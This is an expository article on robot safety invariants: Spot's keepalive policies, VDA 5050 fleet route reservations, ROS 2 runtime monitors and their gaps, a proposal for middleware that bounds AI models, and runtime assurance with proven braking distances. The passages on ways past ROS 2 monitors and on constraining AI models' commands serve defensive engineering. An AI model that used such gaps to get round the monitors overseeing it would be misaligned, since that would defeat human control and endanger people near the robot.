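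Version 3.3 made the E-Stop service optional. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes the more flexible scheme that absorbed it. A client gives the robot a policy, which is a list of actions and the number of seconds without a check-in after which each one happens. The company's example has four stages:

- After 10 seconds, record an event.
- After 15 seconds, start walking back.
- After 25 seconds, switch off the motors.
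- After 60 seconds, switch off the whole robot.

A check-in at any point resets the policy's timer. If a mission kept Spot walking away at full speed, it would cover 24 metres before turning round and at most 16 metres on the way back, so its motors would shut off before it got back to where it lost contact. A developer who wants the return to succeed has to allow more time for it, which means the robot walks unsupervised for longer.

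The new scheme is an improvement for a robot in a tunnel or a radiation zone, where sitting down at the first lapse in contact could mean losing the machine. It also lets each client choose a response that fits its job. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*, the robot, the tablet and the company's fleet software all used the scheme as of version 4.1.

But Spot can operate with no policy and no E-Stop configuration. Registering an E-Stop endpoint automatically creates a policy with the same timeout, but a client can delete it. Clients can add or remove policies at any time, whereas the old E-Stop configuration could not change while the robot was walking. The library described in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive* includes a function that removes every policy on the robot, including those other clients have set.

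Version 3.3 weakened the worst-case guarantee very little, since a client could already allow itself 18 hours without contact. It weakened the default more. Before 3.3, a program could not switch on the motors if its developer had forgotten about the E-Stop, and a developer who wanted a long timeout had to write down a number that a colleague could question. Since 3.3, a program without an E-Stop can run. Each program may still request a limit on time without contact, but none has to, so someone who sees Spot walking can no longer infer that any client has been in touch with it.

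Other stops still apply to every program. A button on the robot mechanically disconnects motor power, and no software can turn the motors on while it is engaged. The motors also can't power up if any of the robot's software or hardware E-Stops is active. Since version 4.0, some Spots have had a separate "Safety-Related Stopping Function" with a primary and a redundant stop. However, something has to trigger each of these stops, while the heartbeat rule covered the case in which nobody could trigger one.

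A site that wants the old rule back must ensure that every program it runs sets a suitable timeout and leaves the other timeouts alone. People do some of that work. For outdoor tests, the rules of UW Robot Learning (2023), a university laboratory, call for at least two people, nobody downhill of the robot, and a tablet configured for E-Stop.

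## VDA 5050: warehouse robots that may only drive where they have been cleared

A factory typically runs 50 to 200 mobile robots of four to eight types, often from different makers, according to *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023). VDA 5050 is a protocol that lets a single fleet controller command all of them. The German industry associations for car makers (VDA) and machine builders (VDMA) develop it. Version 3.0.0 is set out in *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026).

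Spot could check its heartbeat rule by itself. A fleet needs a rule that no two robots may occupy the same piece of floor. No robot can check that alone, because it has no record of where the controller has sent the others. VDA 5050 therefore splits the work of enforcing this rule between the controller and the robots.

### The released route and the planned route

The controller sends each robot an order, which lists points on the floor (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Every node and edge has a flag marking it as released or unreleased. The robot may drive the released part, called the base, but must not enter the rest, called the horizon, which shows where the controller currently plans to send it next. The controller may release an edge only if it has released the nodes at both ends, and it may release nothing beyond an unreleased edge, so the base is one unbroken stretch.

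The robot must stop at the last node of the base, called the decision point, unless the controller has extended the base by then. According to van Duijkeren and colleagues, a typical base is up to about 6 metres long, so the controller keeps extending it as the robot drives.

The invariant is that no two robots in the fleet ever occupy the same space. It follows from two rules:

- A robot never passes the end of its base.
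- The controller never releases a stretch that conflicts with one it has released to another robot.

VDA 5050 spells out the robot's rule in detail but excludes traffic management logic, so the company that builds the fleet controller has to make sure that logic is correct. If a faulty controller releases the same crossing to two robots, both orders are valid, and neither robot can detect the conflict from its own order.

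The robot's rule is easier to enforce than the Army vehicle's speed limit because the robot receives its stopping point before it sets off, so it can brake in time without reacting to anything. If it travels at 1.5 metres per second and slows at 1 metre per second squared, it has to start braking about 1.1 metres before the decision point.

The controller's task is harder because its information is always slightly old. To stay safe, it should count a stretch of floor as taken from the moment it sends the order, and as free only after the robot reports having left it. Its record then always includes all the floor that the robot may use, even if a message is lost. A lost message can still waste space by leaving free floor marked as taken.

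### Two robots at one crossing

Suppose robot A wants to drive from west to east through a crossing X, and robot B from south to north. B's route includes a waiting point just short of X. The messages could run as follows:

1. **Controller to A:** an order with West, X and East all released. The controller now counts the crossing as taken.
2. **Controller to B:** an order with South and the waiting point released. X and North are in the horizon.
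3. **B to controller:** a status message with a flag warning that its base is running short. The controller can't release X yet, so B brakes and stops at the waiting point.
4. **A to controller:** status messages reporting that it has passed X and then East.
5. **Controller to B:** update 1 to its order, with the waiting point, X and North released.
6. **B to controller:** a status message confirming update 1. B drives on.

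In step 4, the controller should not free the crossing as soon as A reports passing X. A robot counts a node as passed when its reference point is close enough to the node, so A's rear end may still be in B's way.

The update in step 5 repeats the waiting point, which B already has. B accepts an update only if it starts where the current base ends. If an earlier update had been lost, the next one would start further along, and B would reject it instead of driving across the gap. Each update also has a higher number than the one before, so B rejects an old one that arrives late.

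These checks matter because orders travel over a wireless network that doesn't guarantee delivery. If message 1 is lost, A stays where it is and the crossing remains reserved. If A's report is lost, B waits for A's next status message, which is due within 30 seconds. If message 5 is lost, B waits until the controller detects that B hasn't confirmed the update and resends it. These losses delay the robots but don't cause a collision.

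Taking back a released stretch is much harder. If robot B is carrying an urgent part, the controller may need robot A to give up the crossing. VDA 5050 doesn't allow changes to the base, the released part of the route, since the robot may already have driven it by the time a change arrives. The controller can send a command to cancel the order, but the network may lose that too. The controller therefore has to keep the crossing reserved for A until A reports that it has stopped outside it.

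### When the connection drops

The robots and the controller communicate through a message server called a broker. Under the specification, a robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and continues to the last released node. Meanwhile, the broker, which exchanges heartbeats with the robot, informs the controller that the connection has broken.

Spot would sit down if it lost its radio link, but a VDA 5050 robot carries on to the end of the stretch it has been cleared to drive. The controller has reserved that stretch for it, and the reservation still holds when the link is lost. No other robot in the fleet may enter, whether this one stops at once or drives to the end. Stopping at once could leave it in the middle of a crossing, blocking other robots. A well-designed controller puts decision points where a robot can wait. The scanners that detect people are on the robot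 and don't need the network.

The time a robot drives without contact can also be short. The robots that van Duijkeren and colleagues describe drive at 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second, so they finish a 6-metre base in 4 to 9 seconds, which isn't much longer than the 3 seconds after which Spot's tablet made it sit.

However, VDA 5050 sets no maximum length for the base, so a controller may release the whole route at once. A robot on a three-minute trip at 1 metre per second could then drive all 180 metres without contact with the controller. The limit can therefore restrict the robot almost as little as Spot's 18-hour timeout does.

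A longer base lets a robot keep driving through longer radio gaps, but it also keeps other robots off that stretch of floor for longer. In *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles*, Bonetti, Proia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on throughput for their own traffic system on three realistic plant layouts. Lengthening the reserved stretch from 6 to 10 seconds of travel reduced throughput in a small, cramped plant from 208 to 199 tasks an hour, but made no difference in a large plant with one-way lanes.

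Another drawback of carrying on is that nobody can use the protocol to stop a robot that is out of contact, because commands to pause or cancel won't reach it. A site needs a separate emergency stop in any case, because VDA 5050 has no predefined command for one. The robot's status message only reports whether somebody has triggered an emergency stop.

### Robots that plan their own paths

This works best if a released edge corresponds to a known strip of floor. Version 2.1.0, described in VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024), loosened this correspondence by introducing corridors. A robot may leave its line to get around an obstacle, as long as it stays within set distances to the left and right. Its software has to check constantly that the robot is inside the corridor and stop it if it isn't. The invariant still holds, but the controller has to reserve the corridor's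 full width.

Version 3.0.0 is the first to account for robots that navigate freely, according to VDA (2026). Such a robot still gets a list of nodes but chooses its own way between them. Two released routes may therefore look separate on the controller's map even though the robots' paths cross. The robots must report their planned paths in every status message, but a robot may change its plan a moment after reporting it.

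To get firm guarantees back, the controller can define zones. Two types matter most here:

- A robot may enter a **release zone** only after asking the controller and receiving permission.
- In a **coordinated replanning zone**, the robot submits the exact path it wants to take. It may enter or change its path only once the controller has approved.

If no answer arrives in time, the robot has to behave as if the answer were no, even if its order contains released nodes inside the zone. A robot that loses contact may therefore have to stop at the zone's edge, before reaching its decision point.

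The invariant now applies to zones instead of routes. A robot never enters a release zone without permission, and the controller never admits robots that would conflict there. Outside these zones, the protocol does not keep freely navigating robots apart, so they depend on their own sensors. Support for zones is also optional, and each robot reports which types it can handle.

Unlike a base, permission for a zone can expire, and the controller can revoke it. Neither immediately frees the floor space if a robot is already inside. Depending on the zone's settings, the robot stops, drives out or continues. The controller has to treat a revoked permission as valid until the robot acknowledges the change, and even then the robot may still be in the zone. If the robot is out of contact, the controller can't tell whether it entered before the permission expired. Expiry times also require the robot's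 and controller's clocks to agree, which the rule about the base does not.

Another gap arises when somebody takes over a robot by hand in the mode called "intervened". The robot then deletes its zone requests from its status message, even if it is inside a release zone. A controller that relied only on the requests would treat the zone as free. VDA notes that the controller can keep tracking the robot's position instead, but doesn't require it.

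### People and forklifts

The specification "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". It defines no safety requirements and doesn't divide responsibility for safety among the operator, the integrator, the robot's maker and the supplier of the fleet controller. It leaves protection against forged messages to whoever configures the broker.

Under VDA 5050, a released stretch of lane is one that no other robot in the managed fleet has a claim to. The protocol does not track anything outside that fleet, so a person may well be standing in the stretch. Van Duijkeren and colleagues describe factories where the managed robots share their lanes with pedestrians, forklifts and older automated vehicles under separate control. The forklifts are often faster than the robots, and their drivers sometimes park them in the lane.

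A separate safety controller on each robot protects that person. It typically uses certified laser scanners to monitor an area whose size depends on the robot's speed, and it overrides any driving command if something enters that area. These scanners are also the last defence if the fleet controller makes an error.

### Deadlock

A fleet in which no robot moves still satisfies the invariant, so the invariant does not rule out deadlock, where each robot in a group waits for space that another robot in the group occupies. A deadlock never clears by itself. Avoiding it is a liveness problem, and VDA 5050 lists detecting and resolving deadlocks among the fleet controller's tasks but does not describe a method.

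*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated how deadlocks form on floors with one-way aisles. For example, four aisles around a block of shelves might each have room for two robots. If eight robots fill the aisles and the front robot in each needs to turn into the next, none of them can ever move. Every step that led there was safe, since each robot entered an aisle that had room. On two small grids, a controller that admitted robots first come, first served deadlocked in all 36 runs.

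Their remedy is for the controller to run a check before each move that would take the last place in an aisle. The controller looks up where the front robot in that aisle is due to go next. If that aisle is also full, it looks up the next move of the front robot there, and so on. If the chain leads back to the first aisle, the move would close a ring, so the controller refuses it. With this check, none of 48 runs on the same grids deadlocked.

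"No ring of full aisles" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by refusing moves that would violate it. Lin and colleagues prove that some robot can always move while this property holds. Their proof assumes that each aisle has room for at least two robots and that robots move when they are allowed to. The proof covers the fleet as a whole, so an individual robot could still wait indefinitely.

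A fixed order of passage can also cause deadlock if robots wait for one another in a circle, even when every aisle has free space. Lin and colleagues therefore let the planned order lapse after 10 seconds. With a planner choosing routes and the check in place, the fleet delivered 49 vehicles a minute without deadlock. A leading planning method without either safeguard delivered 46 a minute and deadlocked in 6 of 48 runs.

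Those results don't cover a single lane that robots use in both directions, which is common in cramped plants. The three layouts that Bonetti and colleagues tested include two with narrow two-way corridors. Each run lasted about ten hours:

| Plant | Vehicles | Tasks per hour | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two-way corridors | 3 | 137 | 1 |
| | 5 | 208 | 3 |
| | 7 | 189 | 8 |
| Medium, two-way corridors | 8 | 246 | 1 |
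| | 10 | 283 | 4 |
| | 12 | 242 | 13 |
| Large, one-way lanes | 15 | 288 | 0 |
| | 20 | 341 | 1 |
| | 25 | 327 | 4 |

Past a certain fleet size, adding vehicles increased deadlocks and reduced the work done. The system resolved most deadlocks by finding new routes, but in the crowded small and medium plants it failed in 15 to 25% of cases because the vehicles had no way out. Operators then have to move them by hand.

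With the feature that plans a vehicle's passage all the way through a corridor switched off, deadlocks rose from 5 to 17 in the small plant and from 7 to 26 in the medium one. The numbers come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but these increases are large.

There is less evidence on mixed fleets that use VDA 5050 itself. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) uses the protocol to reproduce a deadlock that arises when participants have different models of their surroundings. Giving authority to the participant with the better model avoided the deadlock, but the paper tested only one scenario.

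Preventing every deadlock isn't always the best policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes experiments from 2020 in which one-way aisles, which make deadlocks easy to prevent, performed worse than two-way aisles where the controller had to avoid deadlocks or recover from them. However, the vehicles recovered from hundreds of deadlocks in eight simulated hours, and the detours, which averaged about 20 metres, added kilometres of driving and extra wear.

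## ROS 2: a monitor placed between a robot's programs

VDA 5050 covers the messages between a fleet controller and its robots. Inside a single robot, separate programs read the sensors, plan routes and drive the motors. These programs often send one another commands through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is open-source middleware (software that carries messages between programs). *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that use ROS 2 on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

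ROS calls each of these programs a node. According to ROS's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)*, nodes communicate in three ways:

- **Topics** carry continuous streams of data, such as laser readings. Several nodes can publish on a topic, and several can subscribe to it.
- **Services** carry a request and a reply, for quick questions.
- **Actions** are for jobs that take time, such as driving to a loading bay. A client sends a goal to a server, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and finally returns a result. The client can ask the server to cancel the goal along the way.

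### From ROSRV to ROSMonitoring

In the first version of ROS, any node could publish anything on any topic. *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) showed that this left the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun, able to shoot itself, since neither ROS nor the vehicle's own software prevented it.

Nodes in that version found one another through a central program called the master. Huang and colleagues hid the real master behind a firewall and put their own program in its place. When a node requested the address for another node's messages, the replacement returned a monitor's address instead, so the messages went through the monitor without any change to the nodes. One monitor read the angle of the gun and dropped the trigger message if the gun was pointing at the vehicle. Monitoring added a few milliseconds of delay to messages when more than ten nodes were running.

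ROS 2 has no master to replace, because its nodes discover one another directly. *ROSMonitoring* (Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), a later tool built for the first version of ROS, renames topics instead. Suppose one node publishes on the topic `chatter` and another listens to it. The tool changes the first node's launch file so that it publishes on `chatter_mon`, and its messages no longer reach the listener directly. The monitor subscribes to `chatter_mon` and republishes on `chatter` every message that passes the check.

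The rules are in a separate program called the oracle. The monitor sends it a description of each message, and the oracle returns a verdict. Engineers can therefore write rules in whatever formal language their oracle supports, without changing the code that intercepts messages.

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extends monitoring to services, with the monitor acting as the server to the client and as the client to the server. It also addresses the problem of messages from different topics arriving out of order. In the paper's test, reports on a drone's battery status often reached the monitor before the readings they were based on, so the monitor frequently reported violations that hadn't happened.

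They held messages back until at least one had arrived on every channel, then released the oldest. All the verdicts were then correct, but one channel carried no messages until the battery status changed, so at the test's 25 readings a second, the monitor held some readings for more than two seconds. That is too long for a monitor that has to prevent a collision. The 2024 version for ROS 2 left this reordering out.

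### Following a goal from start to finish

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the tool to actions. ROS 2 builds each action from three services and two topics (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019, *Actions*). The services send a goal, cancel it and fetch its result. One topic carries progress reports, called feedback, and the other carries the status of all current goals.

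The 2024 tool could intercept each of these five channels separately, but it couldn't link messages that belonged to the same goal. The client gives every goal a unique identifier. The extended monitor includes this identifier in the event it sends to the oracle, along with the step that the message represents, such as a request to start. The monitor also keeps a list of accepted goals. An engineer names the action once in a configuration file, and the tool generates the interception for all five channels.

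A rule can now depend on facts that span several messages. For example, "the robot is navigating" becomes true when the navigation software accepts a goal and stays true until it reports that that goal has ended.

### Hiding a message doesn't stop a robot

The monitor can enforce a rule on a topic by dropping the offending message. For an action, it must refuse a forbidden goal with a response that fits the action's protocol. If it simply dropped the goal, the client would wait for an answer that never came. Once the server has accepted a goal, the monitor can no longer refuse it, and dropping the feedback only keeps the client from seeing it while the robot continues to act.

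Paltrinieri and Ferrando therefore give the monitor a different response for each step:

| Message that breaks the rule | What the monitor does | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Keeps it from the server and returns a rejection | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel, then returns a rejection to the client | It may have started, and stops if the server agrees |
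| Feedback or status | Asks the server to cancel and hides the message | It stops if the server agrees |
| Request for the result | Keeps it from the server and returns "unknown" | It carries on |
| Request to cancel | Keeps it from the server and returns a rejection | It carries on |

Refusing a goal is more reliable than cancelling one, because the server may reject a request to cancel. According to *Actions*, ROS's reference for Python programmers, a server accepts every goal and rejects every cancellation by default. Unless the developer changes this default, the monitor can't stop a goal that the server has accepted. The client would then record the goal as rejected while the robot carried it out. Paltrinieri and Ferrando have not yet tested cancellation.

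Even a successful cancellation takes effect only after the robot has begun to move. According to ROS's *Decelerate on cancel*, the standard arm controller by default orders each joint to hold its current position immediately, which can trigger faults in a fast-moving arm. The controller can instead slow each joint at a set rate. A joint turning at 1 radian per second and slowing at 3 radians per second squared takes a third of a second to stop. In that time it turns about 10 degrees, which moves the end of a one-metre arm about 17 centimetres.

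### A robot that folds its arm before driving

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the monitor on a simulated robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. The Nav2 package drives the base, and the MoveIt 2 package plans the arm's movements. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is sticking out, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the robot is driving, so neither can enforce a rule that involves both the arm and the base.

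The monitor enforces three such rules. In the notation of temporal logic, G means "at every moment", ⇒ means "implies", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

- **P1:** G(nav_request ⇒ (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))
- **P2:** G(arm_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active)
- **P3:** G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active)

P1 allows a request to navigate only if the arm is in one of two compact positions, STOWED for travelling empty or CARRY for holding an object. P2 forbids new arm movements during navigation, and P3 forbids opening the gripper.

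In the first scenario, the robot stows its arm and sets off on a five-metre drive. On the way, a program sends a request to move the arm to a position called READY. Without the monitor, the arm unfolds while the robot is driving. The monitor prevents this by blocking the request before it reaches the arm controller, so the robot drives on with its arm stowed. After the drive, the monitor allows the same request.

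In the second scenario, the robot picks up a box and drives with it. Two metres into the drive, a program sends a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot drops the box. When the monitor is running, it refuses the request and the gripper stays closed. In both scenarios, the refusal does not disturb the drive, and neither Nav2 nor MoveIt 2 needed any changes.

These runs show that P2 and P3 can block a conflicting request. They don't test whether P1 can do the same, because the arm was already in a permitted position whenever navigation began.

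### An arm that starts just before the wheels

The three rules also allow the situation they are meant to prevent. Suppose the robot is parked with its arm stowed, and two programs send requests in quick succession:

1. The first asks for the arm to move to READY. The robot isn't navigating, so P2 allows it.
2. A moment later, the second asks the robot to drive five metres. The arm has barely moved and its joints still count as stowed, so P1 allows it.
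3. Nav2 accepts the goal and the robot drives off while its arm unfolds. No program has made a new request, so none of the rules applies.

The time available for this depends on how precisely the oracle defines "stowed". If it allowed each joint an error of 0.05 radians, and the joints accelerated at 1 radian per second squared, the arm would still count as stowed for about 0.3 seconds after it started moving. Two unrelated programs would rarely send their commands within that interval, but a planner that sent both commands together could do so every time.

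The missing condition is that no arm movement may be under way when navigation begins. The gripper needs the same condition, or it could start to open just before the robot drives off with a box. Both fit in a fourth rule:

**P4:** G(nav_request ⇒ ¬(arm_active ∨ gripper_opening))

Here arm_active means that the arm has an unfinished goal, and gripper_opening means that the gripper has an unfinished goal to open. The monitor can track both by goal identifier, as it already does for navigation.

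A second gap arises because navigation counts as active only once Nav2 has accepted the goal. An arm request that arrives between the navigation request and its acceptance therefore also satisfies P2. The monitor can close this gap by counting a goal as active from when it forwards the goal until the server rejects it or reports that it has ended. Similarly, a VDA 5050 controller has to count floor space as taken as soon as it sends the order.

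These rules are meant to keep the arm folded for the whole drive, written formally as G(navigation_active ⇒ (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry)). A monitor can observe the arm's movements but not prevent them, so it has to refuse requests instead, and the rules about requests must together guarantee the condition on the arm. With P4 and the wider definition of "active", they do, because the arm is folded and has no unfinished goal when a drive begins, and it can't get a new goal until the drive ends.

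Paltrinieri and Ferrando recognise that an action can satisfy the rules when it starts and break them later, and they propose to work on predicting such cases. Checking the goals already running is enough for the unfolding arm, without prediction. That check would miss another of their examples, in which a robot has finished grasping a fixed handle and shouldn't drive away, because the robot no longer has an arm goal running.

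### Ways past the monitor

Even the corrected rules assume that the arm moves only when the monitor has let a goal through. ROS's *joint_trajectory_controller* describes two ways to send movements to the standard arm controller, an action and an ordinary topic. If the monitor intercepts only the action, it lacks complete mediation, because a program can bypass P2 by publishing a movement on the topic.

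The renaming has a similar gap. It affects only the clients listed in the configuration file, so a program added later can send its goals straight to the server. A site could use ROS 2's optional access-control policies, which define who may communicate about what, to make the server accept goals only from the monitor.

Cancel requests also go through the monitor, which waits for the oracle's verdict before forwarding them. If the oracle hangs, an operator may be unable to cancel a drive, so the robot needs an emergency stop that bypasses the monitor. A monitor can check only the data in the messages, so it can approve a forbidden drive if a joint reading is false.

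### Checks that find bugs, and checks that have them

Testing provides the clearest evidence that such rules are worth writing. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues replayed recorded messages to robots' software with some values altered (*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, 2021). Tests of this kind ordinarily look for crashes, but the researchers also checked invariants such as speed limits and the maximum time between messages.

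One of the systems, the software of an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a written safety specification. The team found 27 bugs in it, 22 of them only by checking invariants. The software didn't crash in those 22 cases, so a test that looked only for crashes would have missed them. The team checked the invariants during testing, but a monitor that can stop a working robot could check many of the same conditions at runtime.

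Most of the systems the team had tested over the years had no safety specification precise enough to test against. The team had to work out some invariants from manuals or how the robot normally behaved. They reported to one developer that a robot's arm could hit the robot's body. Nobody fixed the bug, and the robot later damaged the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair.

Zizyte and colleagues also found that speed checks are easy to get wrong. Several systems broke their limits after receiving a negative speed or the special value "not a number". A check that rejects speeds above 10 will pass −50 and "not a number", because comparing either value with 10 shows neither to be greater. Another mistake is to limit sideways and forward speed separately. With a limit of 1 metre per second on each, a drone can fly diagonally at about 1.4 metres per second.

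Ferrando and colleagues' rule for a simulated Mars rover has the first weakness. The rule is meant to keep the rover from rolling over and allows turns only at speeds of 10 or less, so it would also allow a turn at −50. Whether the rover would turn at that speed depends on how its wheel controller treats negative values.

### What the monitor costs

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay using an action that involves no robot. The client requests the first few Fibonacci numbers, and the server sends the growing list as feedback and then the full list as the result. They varied the number of client-server pairs from 1 to 20, the goals per pair from 1 to 20 and the length of the list from 2 to 20. That gave 7,600 conditions, and they ran each five times with the monitor and five times without.

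The median slowdown was a factor of 6.5. With a single client-server pair, the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. In the largest condition, which had 400 goals and the longest lists, the total time rose from 0.88 to 8.77 seconds with the monitor, or from about 2 to about 22 milliseconds per action.

The ratio is high because the actions are short. If the monitor added the same 20 milliseconds to a ten-second drive, the drive would take only 0.2% longer. A real drive may produce far more feedback than a short list of numbers, but the robot keeps moving while the monitor checks the feedback.

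The delay adds to the monitor's response time, so it matters more when the monitor has to act quickly. A monitor's channels all share one connection to the oracle, so an urgent cancel request may have to wait behind routine feedback. The benchmark ran one goal at a time and didn't measure this wait. Its oracle also approved everything without evaluating a rule, so real rules would take longer.

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier stress-tested their topic monitor. It easily handled 1,000 messages a second, but at 5,000 a second, messages could arrive seconds late. Splitting the work among ten monitors reduced the overhead from about 270% to 9%. The work is harder to split for rules such as P1 and P2, which combine information from the arm and the base.

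### Should middleware keep AI models within bounds?

A monitor that checks ROS 2 actions does not help when a robot's AI model sends a continuous stream of movements instead of separate goals. The standard arm controller can smooth such streams, but only when they are sent through its topic, not its action.

Lee, Chae and Park (2026) argue in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI* that the middleware should keep AI models within bounds. A model may issue unsafe commands, take too long to compute, or overload the network with messages. The motor controller, the processor's scheduler and the network can each handle one of these problems better than the middleware could, but the middleware is the lowest layer with some control over all three.

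One example is a steering command that is safe in itself but takes too long to compute. A filter on steering commands passes it, the scheduler records a late task, and the network carries the command like any other message. The command is out of date and no longer safe by the time it reaches the wheels, but nothing in any of the three components would justify switching to a backup.

ROS 2 already lets developers declare many of the necessary limits. Lee and colleagues point out how little it does to enforce them:

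| What a developer can declare | What ROS 2 does with it |
|---|---|
| The longest time allowed between messages | Reports a missed deadline, but reserves no computing or network time to prevent one |
| The permitted range of a setting | Checks the setting when somebody changes it, but not the commands a model publishes |
| A model's share of the processor and of the network | Applies each separately, without checking that they fit together or suit the model |
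| Active and inactive states for a node | Switches when an operator or a launch script orders it, not when a fault occurs |

Under the proposal, ROS 2 would check every output as a node publishes it, reserve computing and network time together for the model, and hand control to a verified backup if the model went outside its limits. Systems such as SOTER and Safe-ROS already provide this last feature, called runtime assurance, on top of ROS. A short file supplied with the model would set the limits. A sample file allows a forward speed of 0 to 1.5 metres per second and 8 milliseconds of computation per command, at 100 commands a second.

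In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prefer a separate layer that checks each capability an AI agent asks to use, such as grasping an object. Lee and colleagues object that this misses a model that outputs raw movements without asking for a capability. Such a model still has to publish its movements, so a check at that point would cover both kinds of model.

The objection is sound for models that send their commands through ROS 2. But Lee and colleagues have not built the system, and they leave open whether a check could run in well under a millisecond, as a controller that runs 1,000 times a second would require. Their evidence that the surrounding software matters so much comes from AI agents working on computers, not from robots. Their scheme is also voluntary, since a node without a file of limits would behave as it does now. It would become a protocol-level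 invariant only if ROS 2 rejected movement commands from any node without such a file.

Lee and colleagues also admit that layers the middleware never observes could defeat it. An attacker might exploit the process nodes use to discover one another. A network interface might send large messages ahead of small ones, so a stop command that ROS 2 had already approved and sent would have to wait behind camera images.

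## Ground robots and drones: monitors backed by a proof

A ROS 2 monitor can block a drive request, but it can't determine whether a moving robot still has room to stop. A command to keep driving for another tenth of a second may be harmless in an open hall but cause a crash half a metre from a wall. To guarantee that the robot never hits the wall, a monitor needs a model of how the robot moves and must act while the robot can still stop in time.

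De Niza and colleagues' drone likewise had to stay in states from which some command could still keep it inside its virtual fence. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call only such states safe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is unsafe in this sense, even though it hasn't hit anything yet, because no command can prevent the crash.

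### Taking over at the last moment

Runtime assurance keeps a robot in safe states by combining an untrusted controller, a verified fallback and a monitor that switches between them. The untrusted controller might be a neural network, a vendor's autopilot or a person. In May 2016, for example, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

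That system's fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre. The monitor keeps predicting where the manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and starts it when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. The designers wanted it to start as late as possible, because pilots flying low on purpose don't want the computer to interfere. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

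For a robot whose monitor runs at fixed intervals, "as late as possible" has an exact meaning. At each check, the monitor computes whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe if the untrusted controller did the worst thing it could until the next check. If so, the controller stays in charge; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. The robot therefore always remains recoverable until the next check.

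This rule covers everything the controller might do, so developers can replace the controller without repeating the proof, as long as the robot's physical limits stay the same.

### How much room a robot needs

The simplest fallback for a wheeled robot is to brake. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves how much distance braking requires, based on the robot's speed v, its guaranteed braking b, its greatest acceleration A and the longest time e between checks.

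In the worst case, the controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, and then the robot brakes:

1. While accelerating, the robot covers e·v + A·e²/2, and its speed rises to v + A·e.
2. While braking from that speed, it covers (v + A·e)²/(2b).

Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the rule. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

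v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v)

The first term is the basic braking distance, and the second is the extra room needed because the monitor checks only at intervals. For example, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second might brake at 2 metres per second squared, accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and run a check every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check it could cover 0.105 metres and reach 1.1 metres per second. It would then need another 0.3025 metres to stop, for a total of about 0.41 metres.

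The first term alone gives 0.25 metres. The dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle-avoidance method published in 1997, used only that term to decide which speeds were safe. According to Mitsch and colleagues, it neglected the robot's reaction time.

The proof rests on the invariant that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds v²/(2b), the distance the robot needs to stop. This is true at the start, when the robot is standing still. If the robot brakes, the remaining distance shrinks no faster than the stopping distance, so the invariant still holds. If the robot accelerates, the rule allows this only if there will be enough room at the next check. The invariant therefore holds at every check.

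Mitsch and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine software with physical motion. The proof covers robots that drive along circular arcs. They approximate a straight path by an arc of very large radius. The proof holds for any values of the four quantities.

The rule is sometimes stricter than necessary because, to keep the arithmetic manageable, it measures the gap along two perpendicular axes and uses the larger of the two distances. A post half a metre away on the diagonal is only 0.35 metres away along each axis, so the robot in the example is not allowed to accelerate, although half a metre would be enough.

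### Obstacles that move

A person walking towards the robot also shortens the gap. The robot takes up to e + (v + A·e)/b seconds to stop, so the required distance grows by that time multiplied by the obstacle's top speed, V. The robot in the example needs up to 0.65 seconds, so a person approaching at 1 metre per second adds 0.65 metres and raises the required distance from 0.41 to about 1.06 metres.

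A robot cannot prevent every collision, because a person can walk into it while it is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving.

Passive safety allows a robot to halt right in front of a forklift that is going too fast to stop in time. A stronger version, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to react and brake. Suppose a forklift travels at 1 metre per second, its driver reacts within half a second, and it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.75 metres to stop, so the robot has to keep a distance of 1.81 metres.

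Passive safety can also be too strict. If somebody is walking close behind the robot, it has to brake, even though driving on would widen the gap. For places with marked lanes, Mitsch and colleagues prove a version that makes the robot responsible only for obstacles in the area its sensors cover. The robot must also be able to stop before it leaves that area, because an obstacle might be just outside.

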